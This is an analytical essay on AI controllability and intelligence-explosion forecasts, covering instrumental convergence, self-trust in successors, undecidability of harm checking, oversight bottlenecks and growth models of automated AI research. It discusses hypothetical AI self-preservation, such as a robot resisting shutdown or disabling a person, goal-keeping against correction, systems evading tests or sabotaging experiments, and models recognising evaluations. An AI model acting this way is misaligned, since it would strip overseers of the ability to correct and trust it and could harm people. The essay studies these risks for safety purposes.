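The system's past choices don't reveal which model it has learned. So an observer who knows its goal and has watched all its decisions still can't tell which treatment it will choose in new circumstances, or whether that choice will be right. Bellot and colleagues also prove that past behaviour rules out a choice under certain conditions, which are more likely to hold if the new circumstances were common in training.

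Finally, the goal has to include everything the observer cares about. The passenger can predict arriving at the airport, but not whether the driver will run a red light on the way. This problem is easy to miss in chess because the program can only move pieces. Yudkowsky (2015) observes in *Cognitive uncontainability* that a novice can't imagine everything a strong program might do on the board, but knows that it won't knock the board over. In the wider world, a plan may rely on facts that people don't know. Someone in the eleventh century who wanted a cooler house would have understood a plan to bring in river water, but would not have recognised a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution.

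The best reply to the unpredictability argument is that control rarely requires exact prediction. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) argues that it often makes more sense to predict a system's performance or safety than its complete behaviour. In a comment quoted by Yampolskiy, Bostrom told Vinge that much would remain predictable after a singularity, for example that a superintelligence would spread through space at a substantial fraction of the speed of light. This answers the claim that people can know nothing about a greater mind, but it is less reassuring about safety. Few people would find Bostrom's prediction comforting, and engineers would have to predict safety in situations unlike their tests.

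### Goals that serve almost any other goal

Bostrom could make that prediction without knowing the superintelligence's goals, because resources are useful for nearly any goal. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had used the same reasoning in March 2008, when he told a conference audience that even a chess-playing robot could be dangerous. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he points out that a robot can't play chess once it is switched off. A robot whose only goal is to play chess therefore has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off. It also has a reason to acquire more computers and energy, and no reason to avoid hurting people in the process.

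Omohundro expected self-improvement to strengthen these tendencies. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste money. Competitors eventually exploit such inconsistencies, but a system that examines its own design could find and remove them in advance. It would end up consistently maximizing a single measure of value, which economists call utility.

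Bostrom (2012) gave the argument its standard form as two theses in *The Superintelligent Will*. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, so a superintelligence need not have the benevolence or humility that people associate with wisdom. According to the instrumental convergence thesis, many intelligent agents are likely to pursue a few of the same intermediate goals, because these help to achieve a wide range of final goals. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better reasoning, better technology and more resources.

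A modest final goal does not necessarily make a system safe. In Bostrom's example, a system has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as this doesn't require it to give up anything it values. Bostrom is more cautious than Omohundro about expecting agents to remove their inconsistencies, because an agent that never meets anyone who would exploit them loses little by keeping them.

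Turner, Smith and colleagues looked for a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019, final version 2021). Their theorem applies to a simplified world with a finite number of states, where an agent's actions lead from one state to another. A reward function assigns a reward to each state, and the agent follows an optimal policy, the best plan for collecting reward. They define a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an optimal agent could expect when starting from that state, across many possible reward functions.

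Suppose an agent can either let someone switch it off, which leads to one final state, or carry on and choose among three other final states. If the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1, the reward for being off averages 1/2, while the highest reward among the other three states averages 3/4. Carrying on is the best choice under three quarters of the reward functions.

The general proof relies on symmetry. If one action's options include a copy of every option another action offers, swapping the rewards turns any reward function that favours the smaller set into one that favours the larger set. In this sense, "most" reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. Many worlds in which someone can switch off or destroy the agent have this symmetry.

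The theorem does not show that trained AI systems will seek power. Training doesn't produce optimal policies, and Turner and colleagues leave extending the result to real systems for future work. Counting reward functions also doesn't show which ones developers will use. If they reward a system for accepting shutdown, its reward function belongs to the quarter that favours shutdown. This is a mathematical form of Goertzel's objection to picking minds at random. By the theorem's definition, an agent that merely stays switched on also seeks power, even if it harms nobody.

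Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the worry comes from imagining that machines are like people. In a 2019 article, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that the human drive to dominate comes from our evolution as social animals, which machines haven't been through. That is a good answer to anyone who expects machines to be ambitious, but Omohundro's robot would have a reason to resist being switched off even without ambition, because it couldn't achieve its goal while off.

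In an online debate the same year, the computer scientist Stuart Russell described a robot that receives a reward only for fetching coffee. If there is any risk, however small, that a person will switch it off on the way, and the robot can disable that person first, the optimal robot does so. LeCun replied that nobody sensible would give a powerful machine such an objective without safeguards. If the coffee is worth 1 and there is a 1% chance that the person switches the robot off, disabling the person gains the robot only 0.01, so any penalty above 0.01 is enough to prevent this. But designers can only add penalties for harms they have thought of, and modern systems learn much of what they pursue from training, where nobody writes out a complete list of penalties.

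Thorstad has a more thorough objection. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to confuse:

- Power would help many agents to achieve their goals.
- Many agents would pursue power.
- Many agents would pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose its own.

The argument for catastrophe depends on the last claim, which doesn't follow from the others. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. An AI system could have several goals that restrain one another in the same way. Thorstad accepts that developers will probably misalign their systems to some degree. A system that cares slightly too much about green tea is misaligned, but a catastrophe would require one that gives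 far too little weight to human disempowerment, or that values something else enough to outweigh it.

Training has produced goals that nobody intended. One simple agent learned to open chests with keys, and when researchers moved it to a place with plenty of keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that language models understand far more about what people mean than this agent did. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

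This shows that the model can give the right answer, but not that the answer would guide its actions during a long task. The models behind the agent that attacked another company's platform in July 2026 could presumably have explained why hacking is wrong. Even so, Thorstad is right that the argument is incomplete. Instrumental convergence gives good reason to expect that resources and continued operation will be useful to capable agents, but predicting a catastrophe also requires showing that these agents will have few other values to hold them back.

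In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) uses decision theory to reach a similar view. He finds an element of truth in the thesis but thinks it may predict little, because one can't always rank an agent's options by power without knowing its goals. The thesis predicts more about agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power.

### Whether successors keep the same goals

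One of Bostrom's convergent goals is to keep one's present goals. In Omohundro's example, an agent that loves books would fail badly by its own standards if someone changed it into one that burns them. Both writers allow exceptions, such as when an agent might adopt a new goal to make its promises credible or delete part of its goals to save memory. Where the argument holds, a system would try to pass good goals on to its successors, but it would also resist anyone who tried to correct bad ones.

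A system could also try to pass on its goals and fail. If it can't predict a more intelligent successor's exact actions, it has to approve the design on general grounds. In 2013, Yudkowsky and the mathematician Marcello Herreshoff studied this problem in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*. Their agents act only on mathematical proof, and a design "tiles" if it approves successors of the same kind, which approve further successors, like a pattern repeating across a floor. They found that such an agent has difficulty trusting a successor that reasons as it does:

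1. The agent takes an action only if it can prove that the action serves its goal.
2. It considers building a successor that follows the same rule and uses the same system of proof.
3. It can't check the successor's future actions one by one. Instead, it has to show that whatever the successor proves is true.
4. Since both use the same system, this means showing that whatever the agent itself can prove is true.
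5. By a theorem of the logician Martin Löb, a system of this kind can prove "if I can prove X, then X is true" only when it can already prove X. If it could prove this for every X, it could prove everything, including falsehoods.

So the agent can verify a successor that uses a weaker proof system, but not one whose system is as strong as its own. After enough generations, the successors could prove very little, even though self-improvement is meant to make them more capable.

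The usual reply is that nobody needs this kind of certainty, since people trust their own future judgement without proving that they are always right, and engineers rely on tests. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff suggested partial ways around the obstacle, and later researchers tried reasoning with probabilities. The result doesn't show that goals must drift. But without certainty, each generation carries some risk of error, and even a small risk matters over enough generations.

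If each new generation keeps the intended goals with probability 0.99, the chance that 20 generations in a row keep them is 0.99^20, or about 82%. At 0.95 per generation, it is about 36%.

These figures assume that success in one generation doesn't change the chance of success in the next. In practice, the generations might share a training method that either always works or always fails. A 5% risk would then apply only once, and the overall chance of success would be 95%. But later systems may be harder to check. If the risk per generation is 1% for the first five generations, 2% for the next five, 4% for the five after that and 8% for the last five, the overall chance of success falls to 46%.

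Correction changes the result much more. In the 0.95 case, suppose that developers test each new system before it builds the next, catch nine out of ten systems with the wrong goals, and rebuild those until they pass. The chance of getting through 20 generations without a failure then rises from 36% to 90%. If the tests catch half of the bad systems, it rises only to 59%.

Developers might also be able to repair a mistake they had missed earlier. Suppose there are no tests, but whenever a system has the wrong goals, the next generation has an even chance of having the right ones again. After either 20 or 200 generations, the probability that the current system has the right goals is then about 91%. Without any correction, the chance of keeping the right goals for 200 generations is less than one in 28,000.

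Preserving people's ability to correct mistakes therefore matters more than making each step nearly perfect. The argument about instrumental goals is most worrying here, because all these calculations assume that a system with the wrong goals doesn't interfere with the tests or the repairs. According to Bostrom's reasoning, such a system would have a motive to interfere.

### What no program can decide

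Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues argued in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, published in 2021, that the theory of computation itself rules out perfect control. They start from the halting problem. In 1936, Turing proved that no program can correctly decide, for every program and every input, whether that program will eventually stop or run forever. The argument then goes as follows:

1. Suppose that someone has written a perfect harm checker. Given any program and any input, it always answers correctly whether running that program would harm people.
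2. Take any program T and any input I, and ask whether T stops when it runs on I.
3. Write a new program that first runs T on I inside a harmless simulation. If T ever stops, the new program then does something harmful.
4. The new program harms people if T stops, and harms nobody if T runs forever.
5. The harm checker's verdict on the new program therefore reveals whether T stops. This would solve the halting problem, which Turing proved impossible, so no perfect harm checker exists.

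Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that nobody can guarantee a superintelligence will stay contained, because perfect containment would require detecting harmful behaviour before it happens.

The proof is sound, but it doesn't depend on anything specific to superintelligence. The same steps show that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will ever print the letter A. Yampolskiy cites a more general result, Rice's theorem, which covers every non-trivial kind of program behaviour. That theorem also applies to word processors, which people can control, so it alone doesn't show that a superintelligence would be uncontrollable.

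The impossibility applies to a checker that must handle *every* program. Many individual programs are easy to judge. For example, anyone can prove that a program that adds two numbers, prints the sum and stops will not print a letter. Engineers have also proved properties of much larger programs that they wrote with a proof in mind. The seL4 operating system kernel has a mathematical proof that its code meets its specification. As with Zhang and colleagues' proof about modifications, a developer only has to judge the case at hand.

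A checker could also approve a program only when it finds a proof that the program is safe, and reject everything else. It would reject many harmless programs but never approve a harmful one, and no theorem rules out such a checker. Containment also doesn't always require prediction. An operator can stop a program after an hour whether or not it would have stopped by itself.

Real computers have finite memory, which makes the halting problem solvable in principle. One could list every state the machine can be in and check whether it ever repeats one. This is less helpful in practice because even 300 bits of memory have more possible states than there are atoms in the observable universe.

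Proving an advanced AI system safe would be difficult for more practical reasons. Someone would have to define harm precisely and describe the world well enough to show which actions cause it. The system would also need an internal structure that people can reason about, and the billions of weights in a language model don't provide one. If the system can rewrite itself, the proof has to cover its successors as well, which brings back the problem of self-trust. Computability theory doesn't show that any of these requirements is impossible to meet.

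### When research outruns oversight

People could lose control of a system that is predictable, well designed and provably safe in principle because nobody had time to check it. The AI safety researcher Simon Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, estimates how much there would be to check. If a company runs 10,000 AI researchers that each produce about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) per second, together they write roughly a trillion tokens a day. A thousand people who read 250 words per minute, 40 hours a week, get through about a hundred million words a day, so the AI researchers write about 10,000 times more than the people can read. If the number of AI researchers grows with the world's AI compute, which has doubled every seven months, the ratio reaches a million to one after four years.

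The company would therefore need AI systems to summarise the work, turning every 10,000 pages into one, and people would have to trust the summaries. Lermen also expects reviewers to grow complacent if the first few rounds of results are correct. Reviewers could use automated monitors that read the models' written reasoning, but models don't always reason in writing, and some research could make their reasoning unreadable.

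Auditors of human laboratories also manage without reading everything, by checking samples. If one work log in a hundred contains a serious problem, a random sample of 300 logs has a 95% chance of including at least one such log. But if only one log in a million records a sabotaged experiment, the same sample has a 0.03% chance of including it. The volume of logs is therefore most dangerous when failures are rare or hidden, as they would be if a system were trying to avoid detection.

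Lermen worries more broadly that automation will speed up capability research more than safety research, because capabilities are easier to score. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of software engineering, the best models' scores rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Nobody has such a clear score for honesty or willingness to accept correction, and models may behave differently when they recognise a test. When Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Claude Mythos Preview model, it found signs in 29% of transcripts that the model had recognised a test, though the model mentioned this in only about 1%.

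Institutions are even slower. In *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025) use "adaptation lag" to describe safety measures and governance falling behind AI capabilities. They estimate that most safety practices take more than two years to prepare, and think it possible, though very uncertain, that AI agents could one day advance to catastrophic capabilities within about a year. When they wrote, government institutes tested models only before release, so fast progress inside a company could have surprised governments.

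AI can speed up safety research too, and companies have already begun to use it this way. Every improvement in AI would then also provide better safety researchers, in almost unlimited numbers. This is the most hopeful answer to the speed argument, but if capability is already growing faster than oversight, speeding up both equally makes oversight fall behind sooner. Suppose that capability doubles every four months and people's ability to oversee it doubles every eight. After two years, capability has grown 64-fold and oversight 8-fold, so the ratio of capability to oversight has grown 8-fold. If AI makes both grow three times as fast, that ratio grows 512-fold in the same two years.

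To close the gap, AI would have to help safety research more than it helps capability research, or companies would have to hold back capabilities until safety caught up. Automation could help a great deal with the safety work that has clear scores, including some parts of interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. For the rest, Lermen identifies a circular problem, in which people would need a trustworthy AI system to oversee the others, but safety research has yet to solve how to build one. The gap also depends partly on how much compute companies choose to give each kind of research.

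### Which arguments need an explosion

Unpredictability doesn't require an intelligence explosion. Since the 1990s, chess programs have made moves their programmers couldn't foresee, without ever becoming able to do anything besides play chess. The computability argument doesn't require intelligence at all, since it applies to every general-purpose programming language.

To have instrumental goals, an agent must make long-term plans and be able to act on them. It doesn't have to improve itself, but an intelligence explosion would make the worst outcome more likely. Bostrom thinks the incentive to become more intelligent is especially strong for an agent that could become the first superintelligence, and Tarsney finds that instrumental convergence is most predictive when an agent could gain nearly absolute power. An agent with many equally capable rivals has less to gain from trying to take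 over.

Goals could also drift if people designed 20 generations of systems over several decades, but they would have years to discover each mistake. An intelligence explosion might leave only days, and the calculations above show how much depends on correcting mistakes.

Only the speed argument depends on rapid growth, and even it doesn't require a singularity. Lermen's growth model is an ordinary exponential, with p = 1. The part about reading doesn't depend on growth, since 10,000 AI researchers that never improved would still write far more each day than a thousand people could read.

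## Estimates of whether automated AI research would speed itself up

Thorstad objects that ideas get harder to find, but AI might add researchers fast enough to make up for this. Economists have tried to work out whether it would, using growth models and, more recently, data on AI itself.

### From the whole economy to AI software

The models derive from the theory of semi-endogenous growth, which the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. In this theory, each new idea is harder to find than the last, so a fixed number of researchers makes slower and slower progress. Technology can keep growing exponentially only if the number of researchers grows too.

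In 2017 Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modelled production as many tasks, with machines taking over a growing share. The tasks that still need people then hold back the rest, which economists call the Baumol effect. Tadepalli (2026) explains in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this is why they emphasised full automation as the condition for explosive growth. In 2021 William Nordhaus looked for early signs of a singularity in economic statistics and concluded that it was not near.

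Those studies dealt with the whole economy, but a company could automate AI research long before anyone automates mining or nursing. In 2023 Tom Davidson, who has since worked on most of the models in this field, simulated AI gradually taking over tasks in both AI research and the wider economy. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), he and Daniel Eth asked the narrower question of whether better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating while the stock of chips stayed the same. They call this a software intelligence explosion. It could start sooner than one that depends on hardware, because a company can use better software almost at once, while a new chip factory takes years to build. In 2026 Davidson and three co-authors again included feedback from hardware and the rest of the economy.

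### Why the models measure efficiency

In nearly all of these models, A stands for the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it does with a given amount of compute. Efficiency is easier to measure than intelligence, because researchers can pick a level of performance and check how much the compute needed to reach it has fallen. OpenAI found, for example, that the compute needed to run a leading image recognition system fell by a factor of 18 between 2012 and 2017, so efficiency doubled about every 15 months.

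For language models, Forethought cites an estimate that training efficiency doubled every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a range of 5 to 14 months. Another analysis found that the cost of running equally good models halved every 3.6 months, but part of the drop came from cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins. Eth and Davidson settled on a doubling time of about six months for both training and running efficiency.

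More efficient software also directly increases the amount of research labour available. If a company can run 10,000 artificial researchers on its chips, and new software halves the compute each one needs, the company can run 20,000. There is no comparable rule for how much more research a system does when it becomes more intelligent.

Because of this choice, the models describe an increase in the number of researchers but not in their ability. Ord calls the result an "efficiency explosion". Tadepalli points out that standard models imply that enough first-year computer science students could together outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, observe that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that mostly produced nonsense, would achieve little. This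 limitation matters less for models that begin with AI as good as human researchers. Ord suggests that from that point they may even give a lower limit, because the AI could also work on making itself more intelligent.

### The threshold at r = 1

The central equation is

dA/dt = δE^λ A^(1−β)

where E is the research workforce and δ is a constant for its productivity. As before, λ allows for duplicated work and β for ideas getting harder to find. The threshold follows in four steps:

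1. Divide both sides by A. This gives the growth rate of software efficiency, g = δE^λ A^(−β).
2. If the workforce stays the same, g falls as A rises. To keep g constant, E^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so A doubles λ/β times for each doubling of E. This ratio is the returns to research, r.
3. Now let AI do all the research on a fixed stock of compute. The workforce is then proportional to efficiency, so E = cA for some constant c.
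4. Put this into the growth rate, which becomes g = δc^λ A^(λ−β). It rises as software improves if λ is greater than β, which means that r is above 1.

Growth is exponential when r = 1, slows down when r is below 1, and speeds up when r is above 1. In the last case, the equation has a finite-time singularity unless generation times have a minimum.

Suppose nobody duplicates anyone's work, so λ = 1. At r = 1.4, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1/1.4), or about 1.64, times as much research as the one before. The workforce has also doubled, so the next doubling takes 1.64/2, or about 0.82, times as long. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 2.38 times as much research as the last, so with twice the workforce it takes about 1.19 times as long. The table shows what happens if the first doubling takes six months.

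| r | Second doubling | Fifth doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 4.9 months | 2.7 months | 1.0 month | 2.4 years |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 0.8 | 7.1 months | 12 months | 28.5 months | 12.3 years |

After ten doublings software is about a thousand times as efficient in every row.

However, r only describes what happens after AI takes over the research. The takeover could sharply speed up progress, because a company might go from thousands of researchers to millions. If progress suddenly became ten times as fast and r was 0.8, the pace would return to its old level only after software had become 10,000 times as efficient. If efficiency had been doubling every six months before the takeover, that would take less than two and a half years. So a value below 1 rules out self-sustaining acceleration, but not a few years of extremely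 fast progress.

### How economists estimate r

The simplest method is to divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of running AI rose about 2.5-fold a year, while staff at leading laboratories rose about 2.4-fold. These are logarithmic growth rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so their ratio, r, is 1.07.

Ho and Whitfill measured research effort in each field by the number of published papers. Erdil and colleagues studied chess programs in 2024, and Davidson and Houlden relied on computer vision in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

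| Estimate | What it measures | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Erdil and colleagues | Chess programs | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |

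All but one of the central values lie above 1, and all but one of the ranges include it.

The estimate of r also depends on what counts as research effort. Ho and Whitfill calculated it using data from OpenAI, where spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year after late 2022 and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled each year. If staff are the only input, r is 1.29, which is above the threshold. If compute accounts for two thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate from laboratories' spending, r is about 0.96, which is below it.

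Paper counts can also miss relevant work from other fields. Language models use residual connections, a technique inspired by work on computer vision, but a count of papers on language leaves that work out. Effort outside the leading companies has probably grown more slowly than effort inside them, so including it would raise r. For output, researchers have only an average rate of progress and have to assume that progress was steady.

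Growth in compute may also bias estimates of r upward. Compute grew very quickly throughout the period, and some software improvements help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, gives much larger gains with a lot of compute than with a little. Some apparent progress in software may therefore be due to growing compute, and r could be lower once that growth stops. On the other hand, most estimates ignore the substantial improvements made after initial training.

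Davidson and Houlden's simulation needs several further inputs, including the initial speed-up from automation and how far software can improve. A reader of the online version complained that half the inputs to one estimate came from asking five laboratory employees to guess, and worried that others would mistake formal presentation for evidence. That worry is fair for this whole literature. The equation comes from the study of economies where research and productivity grow by a few percent a year, but here it has to describe a workforce that could grow a hundredfold in months.

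### The case for a tenfold speed-up

In September 2026, *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) brought the estimates of r to a much wider audience. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They wrote in a personal capacity, according to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026). Eth and Davidson are also authors, so the paper partly restates their own argument with more prominent backers.

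Chan and colleagues first estimate how large an automated research workforce could be. OpenAI can generate roughly ten trillion tokens a day. On a set of research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens for work that would take a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million artificial researchers, though they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The calculation assumes that expert-level systems will cost no more to run than today's.

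They use Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of r, which run from 1.2 to 1.9 across three fields of AI. They conclude that if r stayed at these levels and nothing else slowed AI progress, it would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. A year's progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

The calculation is in the paper's supplement. It averages the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so each doubling of efficiency multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or about 1.31, and takes about 76% as long as the one before. The first doubling takes 4.5 months, a recent estimate for training efficiency. A tenfold growth rate requires about 8.5 doublings. Chan and colleagues round this up to nine, which take

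4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months

The arithmetic is correct. It is cautious in one respect, because the first doubling happens at today's pace, as if the millions of new researchers made no immediate difference.

The value of λ is more questionable. At 1.40, doubling the number of researchers working at the same time would make progress about 2.6 times as fast. Ord and Tadepalli both follow the usual assumption that λ is at most 1, because researchers get in one another's way. The date depends on λ − β and not just on r. If r stays the same, the tenfold speed-up takes about 23 months when λ is 1 and 44 months when λ is 0.5.

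The estimates of r are also uncertain. The 90% intervals for the three fields are 0.73 to 2.09, 0.38 to 2.71 and 1.07 to 3.21, so a value below 1 is quite possible in the first two. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that r must eventually fall below 1 as software approaches physical limits. In their example, efficiency has to rise about 370-fold before progress is ten times as fast. Nobody knows whether software efficiency can still rise that much.

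### Compute for experiments

AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. If a laboratory had a million times as many researchers but the same chips, most of the researchers might be waiting for an experiment to run.

How much this matters depends on how easily labour can replace compute. Economists often describe this with a formula in which today's labour, L, and today's compute, K, both equal 1:

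research output = (½L^ρ + ½K^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is above 0, labour and compute are substitutes, and enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. For instance, researchers might design experiments more carefully and so need fewer of them. If ρ is below 0, labour and compute are complements. As L grows without limit, L^ρ approaches zero, and output can't rise above (½)^(1/ρ). For ρ = −0.2, that ceiling is 2⁵, or 32. Accordingly, Davidson (2025) finds in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* that an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress about thirtyfold today, so a year's progress would take about 12 days. But the ceiling is only 4 for ρ = −0.5 and 2 for ρ = −1.

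In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to find out which case applies. They fitted two versions of such a formula to data they collected on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute and labour were substitutes in the baseline version but complements in the other, which accounts for the size of the leading models because an experiment may have to be nearly as large as the model it is meant to improve.

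Suppose that a laboratory's compute grows a hundredfold, and its largest model takes a hundred times as much compute to train. The laboratory then has a hundred times as much compute for research, but it can run no more experiments at the scale of its largest model than before. If only experiments at that scale matter, better software doesn't remove the shortage by itself, because it reduces the compute needed for experiments and for the next large model in the same proportion. Chan and colleagues accept that the limited data would then rule out a software intelligence explosion.

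Whether small experiments are good enough is therefore one of the most important open questions, and data from four companies can't settle it. Some small tests mislead, as the transformer's modest advantage at low compute suggests. But researchers already use trends from small training runs to predict how well much larger models will perform, and a big automated workforce might improve these predictions.

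Even a middle value of ρ, 0, would reverse the usual conclusion. Output then depends on labour and compute raised to fixed powers, and Ho and Whitfill's estimate of compute's share gives labour a power of about one third. Doubling the workforce while compute stays the same multiplies research output by only 2^(1/3), an increase of 26%. This cuts r to a third of its estimated value, so 1.89 becomes 0.63 and 1.26 becomes 0.42. If the same cut applies to the λ in Chan and colleagues' example, each doubling takes almost one and a half times as long as the last, instead of 76% as long. Under this assumption, software progress would keep accelerating only if the uncorrected r were above 3.

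### Training time and data

A long training run delays the next generation of AI no matter how many researchers are available. Today's largest runs can take three months or more. In Chan and colleagues' example, the third doubling of efficiency takes 2.6 months and the ninth about two weeks, so the later doublings would have to happen without a full training run as long as today's.

They mention two ways around this. Developers can keep improving one model after its initial training, or use better training methods to reach the same level in less time. But if a company uses a twofold gain in training efficiency to halve the length of a run, it can't also use that gain to train a more capable model in the original time. Chan and colleagues say there is no direct evidence on how far either approach can go.

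Data could also run short, because the supply of text on the Internet is on course to grow too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models now learn largely from their own attempts, because a computer can check whether an answer is right. AI research is partly similar, since an agent can change a training method and measure the result. In biology, checking an answer may require a laboratory experiment, so an explosion in AI software need not bring equally fast progress in medicine.

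### Tasks that resist automation

The calculation of r = 1 assumes that AI does all the research. Tadepalli instead assumes that AI can do a gradually growing share of the tasks but never quite all of them. His model has separate conditions for efficiency and for capability, which he defines as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all.

Both conditions have to hold. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research. Suppose that AI can do half the tasks and has unlimited compute. If no task can make up for another, research can at most double, because people can concentrate on the other half. With the degree of substitution that Tadepalli uses, the limit is about sixfold. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of compute has to cover more and more tasks, and the number of artificial researchers doesn't grow.

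Tadepalli estimates how fast capability improves by combining METR's time horizon with the lengths of 96 tasks from METR's tests. He calculates that each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60% of the work that people still do. If people still did half the work, one doubling would reduce their share to 20% and a second would reduce it to 8%. But METR chose these tasks to test models, so they may not resemble the mix of work in a real laboratory, where some jobs are hard for reasons other than length.

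On Tadepalli's central figures, returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, and both must exceed 1 for an explosion. When he drew each uncertain input at random 200,000 times, both exceeded 1 in 49% of draws. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, since it depends on the ranges he chose. The finding that efficiency is the more likely obstacle is more robust, because efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of draws. Uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

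His model counts only the compute that runs artificial researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) lists compute for experiments and compute for training as separate possible bottlenecks, and the 49% figure includes neither. In the 2026 model by Davidson and his co-authors, automating both software and hardware research fast enough can lead to an explosion even though some tasks remain hard to automate. The model shows that an explosion is possible in principle, but laboratories have not published enough to show which tasks will take longest to automate.

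### Evidence that could settle the matter

AI has already made research faster, but this does not show whether r is above 1. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's November 2026 estimate that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, says that a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. r measures whether it compounds, and a single doubling of the pace could occur with r above or below 1. A pace that kept rising while staff and compute stayed the same would be better evidence of compounding.

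Ho and Whitfill think that researchers could learn little more from statistics on past progress and that experiments would be more useful. A laboratory could give its researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they discover, which would show how well labour can replace compute. It could also test whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones, or measure how much progress comes from better data. Many research groups could run most of these experiments, but checking a result at the largest scale takes as much compute as training a leading model, and only a few companies have that much.

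## What AI laboratories have automated, and what went wrong

The few companies that could run such experiments rarely share data about their own research. But in 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both published figures on how much of their research AI was doing, and Anthropic let METR examine its internal records. AI had taken over much of the programming and many of the experiments, while people still chose the problems.

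### How much of the work AI does

Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, now writes most of the company's code. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude's share of new code was in the low single digits before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its programming agent Claude Code. By May 2026 it was more than 80%, and the typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. By Anthropic's count, the share of work that Claude did under only high-level supervision also rose, from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August.

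Lines of code are a poor measure of research. A model may write ten lines where a person would write three, and Anthropic thinks the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Even if programming did become eight times as fast, a whole project would speed up much less. If programming used to take half the working time, the project would now take 1/2 + 1/16 = 9/16 as long, so work would go about 1.8 times as fast. The rest of the work would then limit the speed, as code review already does at Anthropic, where people can't review new code as fast as Claude writes it.

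In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 research staff to compare how much they produced with its best model to how much they would produce without any AI. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic suspects the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR has found that programmers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

Some of Anthropic's tests come closer to research itself:

| Test | Earlier result | Later result | Weakness |
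|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the most open-ended programming tasks | about 26% (November 2025) | 76% (May 2026) | Another copy of Claude judges success |
| Speeding up code that trains a small AI model | about 3 times (May 2025) | about 52 times (April 2026) | Depends on how slow the starting code is |
| Suggesting a better next step than the researcher took | 51% (November 2025) | 64% (April 2026) | Includes only moments when the researcher went astray |

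Claude is far better than people at the narrow kind of work in the speed-up test, where a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times as fast. The result of the last test, which measures judgement, is easy to misread. Anthropic took 129 moments from real work sessions when a researcher had made an unhelpful choice, showed Claude only the session up to that point, and asked what it would do next. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. If good and bad choices were equally common, Claude's suggestion would be better than the researcher's choice in about 42% of cases.

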